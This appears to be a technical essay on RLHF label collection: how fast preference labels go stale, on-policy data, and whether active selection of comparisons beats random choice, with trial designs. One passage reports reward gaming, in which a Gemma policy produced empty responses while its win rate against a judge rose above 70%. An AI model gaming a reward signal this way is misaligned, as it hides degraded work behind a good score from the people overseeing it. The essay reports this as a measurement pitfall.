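In tests that used a large reward model in place of evaluators, the method raised a small policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new labels. This gain doesn't measure the effect of stale labels alone, because the method also loosened the drift penalty by measuring drift from the previous policy instead of the original one. In single runs, standard training reached 59.6%, the looser penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%.

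The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary too wildly to use, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. Correcting for stale labels therefore explains perhaps a third of the gain, possibly less. Refreshing the reward model more often made the results worse, probably because part of the training system had to restart each time.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of batched collection with 1,000 prompts each. They trained the reward model on labels from the newest round only, on a sample of the same size from all rounds, or on all the labels. Using all the labels worked best, partly because there were more of them. The same-sized sample did slightly better than the newest round alone, so replacing some fresh labels with old ones did no harm. A developer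 should therefore keep its old labels when new ones arrive. Further rounds helped less after the third.

These simulations also suggest measuring staleness by how far the policy has moved rather than by the age of the labels. The log ratio from the drift penalty gives this distance in units called nats. With labels from only the first round, quality collapsed once the policy was about 200 nats from its starting point. In the 2019 style tasks, the researchers held the policy to 6 or 10 nats, which may be why fresh labels made no difference there. The models were different, so 200 nats is not a general limit, but a developer can track the distance without collecting more labels and order a new batch of labels when the distance grows large.

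Some reward signals stay accurate for longer than others during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), an automated judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 training steps. The tasks had answer keys, so the judge's target was better defined than human preference. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a way to update the reward model during training from the policy's own responses, also without new human labels.

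### Responses from other models

Much of the recent evidence for on-policy data compares a policy's own responses with those of different models, which differ more than versions of one model a few weeks of training apart. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with direct preference optimization, using an AI for all the labeling. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, from each kind of data. The second round starts from the model trained on other models' responses in the first round.

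| Model | Starting win rate | Round 1, others' responses | Round 1, own responses | Round 2, others' responses | Round 2, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models'. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own, but after a round on other models' responses, it gained far more from its own. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones, which its own responses can provide. On this view, a developer starting with a weak model should begin with existing comparisons and save its evaluators for later rounds.

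*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model's own responses. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from another model's preference pairs, and often nothing. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that repeatedly consulting a judge during training can greatly increase annotation costs. It describes a cheaper alternative, which is to generate one batch of on-policy responses and mix it with older data.

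Lambert cites *RewardBench 2* (2025) as support for on-policy data, but its experiment didn't measure how fast labels lose value. It trained one policy against 17 reward models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. This is a reason for developers to be cautious about borrowing a highly ranked reward model.

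Li and Yan question whether both responses in a pair should come from the latest policy. They prove, in a simplified setting, that one method that samples both this way can get stuck comparing two poor responses while hardly ever trying the good one. They propose pairing a response from the current policy with one from the previous version, but they haven't tested this with people.

### A trial that could settle the question

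Nobody has measured how much value a human label loses in a week. Asghari and colleagues compare one-off, periodic and continuous training, which the next section describes. But to choose a schedule, a developer needs a trial with real evaluators that varies the delay and keeps label quality constant.

A developer could test this by varying the age of the responses instead of the date of the labels. The developer would save the policy regularly during training. Evaluators would then judge pairs of responses from the current version and from versions a day, a week and a month older, mixed at random in the same sitting. The same evaluators would judge every version under the same instructions, with check questions drawn from every version so that none stood out. The developer would train one reward model on each age group, with equal numbers of labels, and continue training the current policy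 against each. New evaluators would compare the resulting policies.

The trial would need several training runs per group. If chance differences between runs shift the win rate by about 8 points, a 64% win rate from one run is less than two standard errors from a tie. With five runs, the standard error falls to 3.6 points, and the same result would be convincing.

A second comparison would use responses of the same age and vary only the checking. One group of labels would go straight into training, and another would go in after a week of quality control. If a week's delay lowers the win rate by two points and a week of checking raises it by five, the developer should collect labels in batches. If the delay lowers the win rate by more than checking raises it, the developer should accept the more complicated system and keep evaluators working alongside the training run.

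## Does choosing informative comparisons beat random choice?

Whatever schedule a developer uses, it has to decide which comparisons to send to evaluators. Suppose a user asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the policy answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." An evaluator's choice between these gives the reward model almost no information. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral." gives it more and takes no longer. Both pairs are examples from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose method would send the second pair and skip the first.

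In active selection, the developer generates more comparisons than evaluators can judge, scores each one by how informative its label is likely to be, and sends evaluators only the highest-scoring ones. This uses extra computing to save evaluator time. But the scores are predictions made before anyone has seen the labels. If they are poor, the extra computing produces a sample that is narrower than a random one and no more useful.

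A developer can select prompts, pairs of responses to a prompt, or evaluators. Selecting prompts changes which subjects the data covers, while selecting pairs doesn't change the mix of prompts. We therefore can't infer much about one kind of selection from evidence about another.

### How to score a comparison

One way to find informative comparisons is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings, and look for pairs on which their predictions differ. Another way is to use the gap between the two responses' scores, but researchers disagree about whether to pick the largest or smallest gaps. The table shows that these three rules can each choose a different comparison from the same small pool.

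| Chance that A wins, according to three reward models | Variance of the predictions | Score gap implied by the average | Rule that picks this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.4 | Most disagreement |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Smallest gap |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 2.9 | Largest gap |

The models in the second row all give each response about an even chance of being preferred. People may really be split, in which case more labels won't change the prediction. In the first row at least two of the models must be wrong, and a label will help to show which. Disagreement among the models therefore separates what the reward model has yet to learn from what people will never agree on, as long as the ensemble is varied enough for its models to differ on what they haven't learned.

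In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) choose the pairs of responses with the largest gap in score. They train with DPO, which has no separate reward model, so they calculate an implied score from how much more likely training has made each response. They argue that a model learns most when it is confident and wrong. If the gap is 2, the label gets a weight of 0.88 in the DPO update when the evaluator picks the lower-scored response and 0.12 when the evaluator picks the higher-scored one. A pair with equal scores gets 0.5 whichever response the evaluator picks, so pairs with a large gap have a larger average weight only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. That is most plausible early in training. The rule may also help because responses with very different scores are often easier to tell apart.

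The rule is easy to confuse with its opposite. For example, *CoAct* (2026), which uses this method as a baseline, describes it as picking the pairs the model is least certain about.

Entropy is a score for prompts. It measures how unpredictable the policy's responses are, and developers estimate it from $M$ sampled responses $y_1, \dots, y_M$ to a prompt $x$:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi(y_m \mid x)$$

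The score sums the negative log-probability of every word in a response, so long responses tend to score higher. A 400-word program at 0.5 nats per word scores 200, while a 20-word answer at 1 nat per word scores 20, even though the policy is less certain of each word in the short answer. High entropy also doesn't show that the policy still has to learn what people prefer. A request for a poem has many good answers, and the policy may already write them well.

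Optimal design, a much older branch of statistics, scores a set of comparisons together. Suppose the reward model describes each response by a list of numerical features and gives each feature a weight. If $d$ is the list of differences between the two responses and $p$ the predicted chance that A wins, the label's contribution to what is known about the weights is the Fisher information

$$I = p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$$

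The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win and 0.0475 when one has a 95% chance of winning. The rest of the formula depends on how much the responses differ and in which features.

Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and warmth, and the two responses in every pair are equally likely to be preferred. A pair that differs only by 2 units of accuracy gives 1 unit of information about the weight on accuracy, and a pair that differs only by 1 unit of warmth gives 0.25 about the weight on warmth. A developer who judged each pair separately would keep choosing accuracy pairs and never learn about warmth. The most common criterion, D-optimality, maximizes the determinant of the summed information, which here is the product of the two totals. Two accuracy pairs give 2 × 0 = 0, while one of each gives 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so one of each is better under this criterion.

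Real reward models have far more features. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 for one 7-billion-parameter model. They also note that the formula is only a local approximation when the reward model is a deep network, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good it is.

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that standard designs use labels on pairs where the sign of the reward gap is already known. Suppose a reward model estimates the gap between two responses as 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so it is already clear which response is better. Zhao and Jun score each pair by its margin of error minus the size of its estimated gap. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so they would label the second.

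In a simplified case, there are $d$ unrelated pairs, and one is nearly tied, with a gap of $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a standard design needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every pair right, while their rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200. They also report better results than existing methods on real preference datasets.

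But ranking every pair correctly may be the wrong goal for training a policy, since mistakes on near-ties do little harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the final policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses this by choosing pairs for their effect on the policy. Its method generates many responses to each prompt from the starting model and divides a fixed number of labels among the possible pairs. The developer can set this allocation before labeling starts, without waiting for the results of earlier rounds.

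Evaluators can enter the same calculation. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models in which evaluator $j$ prefers A with probability

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where a larger $\beta_j$ means more reliable choices. For a gap of 1, an evaluator with $\beta = 2$ picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with $\beta = 0.5$ does so 62% of the time. By Fisher information, a label from the first evaluator tells the developer about seven times as much about the gap. Some methods choose the comparison and the evaluator together.

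### Results from 2017 and 2024

In their original experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and generated ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair they sent for comparison. They sent the pairs for which the models' predictions varied most. They then tested random choice instead, using a program that knew the true score in place of contractors. In some tasks, selecting pairs by disagreement between the models gave worse results than choosing them at random.

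The researchers called the method a crude approximation, and three models are a small sample for estimating uncertainty. Selection by disagreement can also favor strange clips that confuse all the models but matter little for a good policy. The researchers thought estimating the value of each label directly would be better, but left this for later work.

Muldrew and colleagues had more success with language models. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to complete movie reviews positively and the other to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 gave the labels and judged the results. In each round the policy wrote fresh responses, and the largest-gap rule picked 128 pairs from thousands of candidates. After 256 labels on movie reviews, the win rate over the starting model was 82% with the rule and 76% with random choice. By 768 labels the difference had shrunk to two points.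 On Reddit posts, the win rate over human-written summaries after 512 labels was 60% with the rule and 56% with random choice.

Selecting prompts by entropy alone did about as well as random choice. Combining entropy with the gap rule worked best on movie reviews, where 512 selected labels slightly outperformed 768 random ones. On summaries, the combination did no better than the gap rule alone. The methods were also indistinguishable in the first round, when the model had no labels to learn GPT-4's preferences from. Each result averages nine runs, which makes these small differences more believable.

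### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Asghari and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics, science and other subjects. Instead of human evaluators, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model scored both responses in a pair, converted the scores to a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled its choice from that probability, so it was inconsistent on close pairs, as people are.

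Their method, information-directed exploration, works in batches of 64 prompts. The current policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to it, each adding its own correction to the main score. These networks act as an ensemble but increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. The system calculates the variance of the 100 predictions for every pair and sends the pair with the highest variance to be labeled. After each batch, it updates both the reward model and the policy.

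They compared this with three simpler methods.

| Method | Who writes the responses | How the method picks the pair | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | At random | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | Policy from the last round | At random | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | At random from 16 responses | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Highest variance among 16 responses | Every 64 labels |

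Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the offline method with 200,000. If this held for human evaluators, the illustrative team of forty could collect the labels it needs in under two weeks instead of more than 18.

The 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate over the starting model with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

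where $n$ is the number of labels and $b$ sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. They project that a million labels with the new method would match a billion offline. For the two matches to fit these curves, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment, and it assumes that both methods would eventually win nearly every comparison. The tenfold gain is a measurement and deserves much more confidence.

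The tenfold gain combines several improvements. The offline method labels only the starting policy's responses, while the new method keeps labeling responses from the updated policy. The online method is the right baseline for measuring what selection adds, because it also generates 16 responses but picks two at random. Asghari and colleagues credit both online training and selection with large gains, but state the tenfold figure only for the two together. A developer that updates its policy every week already has some of that gain, so it shouldn't expect selection to add another factor of ten.

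With earlier online training methods, performance improved for a while and then got much worse. The policy update pushes a response up or down in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that it beats the other response in its pair. Adding a small positive constant to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ prevented the collapse. Keeping an earlier version of the policy or training more slowly gave worse results.

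The same simulated evaluator supplied the labels and scored the finished policies, so the policies faced exactly the standard they had trained on.

### Random Is Hard to Beat

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared active selection with a random baseline that was already online. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using DPO on the current policy's responses. The prompts came from public datasets for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples in each setting. Their selection rule closely follows that of Muldrew and colleagues. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then picks the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implied score.

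AI judges supplied all the labels. Oh and colleagues chose judges of varying quality, from DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. They ran each combination of model, dataset, judge and selection method three times. For each judge, the table shows the average win rate against the starting model.

| Judge | Combinations tested | Combinations in which random choice had the higher win rate | Average win rate, random | Average win rate, active |
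|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 68% | 60% |
| DeBERTa (weak reward model) | 9 | 7 | 85% | 80% |
| Skywork (strong reward model) | 9 | 4 | 64% | 65% |
| Beaver (safety reward model) | 3 | 0 | 67% | 75% |

Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations. Many of the differences are within the noise of three runs, but the results show no general advantage for active selection. With the GPT-5 judges, which were probably the closest to careful evaluators, active selection did worse every time. The 7-billion-parameter model won 53–58% of comparisons with its starting version after training on random pairs and only 49–52% after training on selected ones, so selection removed most or all of the benefit of training.

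A model's win rate can also rise even as its responses get worse. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained against the Beaver judge wrote shorter and shorter responses until all 16 in a sample were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. So Oh and colleagues also tested every model on seven standard benchmarks.

Active selection seemed to partly protect this Gemma model from losing benchmark accuracy. On harmlessness prompts with the Beaver judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random choice but didn't fall with active selection. The random runs varied widely, and their average is consistent with one run losing about 28 points while the other two hardly changed. One collapse in three runs is weak evidence by itself. Across all 27 combinations, average losses of more than nine points occurred six times with random choice and three times with active selection. In one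 of those three, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random choice. Active selection may make collapse less likely, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing comparisons and training on them took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random choice. Oh and colleagues conclude that the overhead is hard to justify for so little benefit.

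### Why the two experiments disagree

The DeepMind method kept every prompt and selected pairs on which its ensemble disagreed, while Oh and colleagues' rule dropped low-entropy prompts and selected pairs on which a single model was confident. If that confidence is justified, the labels mostly confirm the model's existing predictions. The rule works best when the model is often confident and wrong, which may be less common in newer models than in those Muldrew and colleagues trained.

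As a broader explanation, Oh and colleagues argue that modern models learn so much before this stage that any varied set of comparisons is enough to steer them. That would fit the contrast with the 2024 results, but not the DeepMind experiment, whose 9-billion-parameter model also had extensive earlier training. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which they describe as a limitation, so their results are evidence against that rule more than against active selection in general.

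The training method may matter too. The DeepMind team trained a reward model and updated it with every batch. The team also tried online methods without a reward model, as Oh and colleagues did with DPO, but these did only somewhat better than offline training. A separate reward model can apply what it learns from one label to many new responses, which could make each well-chosen label more useful.

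Comparing the two headline results also exaggerates the studies' disagreement about selection, because their baselines differ. DeepMind's tenfold gain is over offline training, while Oh and colleagues compared selection with a random method that already benefited from fresh responses.

Oh and colleagues count computing time as the main cost, but human evaluators cost far more. Selection adds 172 seconds per cycle, which would cost about $0.19 on a chip that rents for $4 an hour. Their batch size suggests 64 labels per cycle, which would cost $83 at $1.30 per ordinary human label. Selection would therefore pay for itself if it saved one label in 400. For a model 100 times as expensive to run, it would have to save about a quarter of the labels. The overhead is a good reason to avoid selection when a cheap AI judge provides the labels, but usually not when people do. The stronger reason not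 to use Oh and colleagues' rule is that it didn't improve the policies.

A delay between batches can still waste evaluator time. With all forty people working at once, the illustrative team would finish 64 usable labels in about nine minutes. If they then waited three minutes for the next batch, the team would lose a quarter of its output. A developer can avoid this by preparing the next batch while people work on the current one, but must then select comparisons with a slightly older reward model.

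Neither study used live evaluators, who might find selected comparisons harder or slower to judge than random ones. If selection doubled the information per label but each label took 50% longer, information per hour would rise by only a third. The "positive" and "Neutral." pair is quick to read, but a reward model's predictions could also be uncertain for two long legal arguments that differ only subtly. Developers should therefore measure the benefit per hour of evaluator time.

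On this evidence, choosing pairs by disagreement in a large ensemble is worth trying, but choosing confident pairs by entropy and score gap is not. The DeepMind result is promising but doesn't isolate the effect of selection, and the 2017 experiments show that a cruder version of the same idea can do harm.

### Tournaments and more varied responses

Sports tournaments have a similar problem, because matches between unequal players provide little information. In a Swiss tournament, each player meets opponents with similar results so far. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, applied this idea to a simulation of 100 items with invented quality scores. Their best version chose pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, measured by a high value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one item beats the other. With fewer than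 2,500 comparisons, it estimated these scores about as well as random pairing did with 17,500.

This 86% saving applies to a much simpler problem than RLHF. A hundred items make only 4,950 possible pairs, so random pairing repeated each one three or four times on average. Each item also had its own score, and nothing learned about one applied to any other. A reward model has to predict preferences for responses outside its training data, and a developer would rarely collect 2,500 labels for a single prompt. Tournament pairing is better suited to ranking a fixed set, such as several dozen versions of a model. It also has to run in rounds, because each set of pairings depends on the last.

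Other methods try to avoid collecting redundant labels. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a label on each pair would change the policy's own parameters, then favors pairs whose effect differs most from those of pairs already labeled. It compresses each effect to a manageable size, such as 8,192 numbers, and scales them all to the same magnitude, because otherwise it would favor short responses. The paper reports better results than earlier selection methods on several models and datasets. Because the selection depends on the policy, the best comparisons for one model may not be the best for another.

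If all 16 responses from the policy say the same thing, no pair is informative, however the pairs are selected. Some researchers therefore change how the policy generates responses. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus during training for kinds of responses that past comparisons have covered poorly. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues) changes how responses are sampled for labeling, and is designed so that the labels improve the policy on what people value. Both papers report gains over existing methods. If a developer's policy has become repetitive, changing how it generates responses could help more than choosing better among near-copies.

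### Using strata and active selection together

The DeepMind experiment took prompts in random order from a varied collection and chose only the pair of responses for each, so it doesn't count against stratified sampling of prompts. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work. A developer can therefore use strata to decide how many labels each kind of prompt gets, and active selection to decide which responses evaluators compare.

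In the $17,000 example with a minimum of 100 labels per stratum, the developer would draw 875 everyday, 219 programming and 100 specialist prompts at random and generate 16 responses to each, or about 19,100 responses. The developer would then use an ensemble of reward models to pick one pair of responses per prompt, and send each pair to an evaluator qualified for its stratum. The number of labels and the mix of prompts would be the same as under random pairing.

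Selecting prompts from the whole pool by entropy or disagreement could undo the allocation across strata. Selecting by entropy favors long responses, so most of the labels could go to programming. Selecting by disagreement is less sensitive to length, but it could concentrate labels on a few strange or badly written requests. A cautious compromise would be to fix 80% of the labels by stratum and give the remaining 20% to the strata where the ensemble disagrees most, after weighting by use.

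The developer should also choose some pairs at random. Selected pairs are unusual by design, so the reward model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary ones. Using random pairs for a tenth of the prompts would be enough to track everyday requests, but would leave only ten random pairs for specialist questions. The developer should probably choose half of the specialist pairs at random, at least until it knows that selection helps there.

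### A trial with live evaluators

A developer could test both ideas with four groups of comparisons.

| | Random pair of responses | Pair with the most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn at random from use | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Prompts drawn by stratum | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Before the trial, evaluators would label a few thousand random pairs to train the ensemble, because disagreement between its models means little until they have learned something about people's preferences. The policy would stay fixed during the trial. The developer would retrain each ensemble after every 2,000 labels so that selection could reflect the new labels.

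Each group should get the same number of evaluator hours, since selected pairs may take longer to judge. The illustrative team needs about 930 paid hours for 10,000 usable labels, so four groups of that size would take just under four weeks. The same people should judge comparisons from all four groups in mixed order. The developer would record how long each judgment took, and would have a second person judge some of the comparisons to see whether selection lowered the agreement rate.

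The developer would then train a reward model and several policies on each group's labels. New evaluators would compare the policies, making at least 500 comparisons per stratum, and the developer would weight the strata by use to get an overall result. Only a second collection of labels would show how much the result depends on which comparisons happened to be in each group, because repeated training runs use the same labels.

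The developer could also express the result in evaluator time by training policies on smaller portions of each group's labels. If 465 hours of labeling selected pairs produced as good a policy as 930 hours of labeling random ones, selection would have the same effect as doubling the team. If the two groups' policies were equally good at every number of hours, the developer could keep drawing pairs at random and would not need to run an ensemble.
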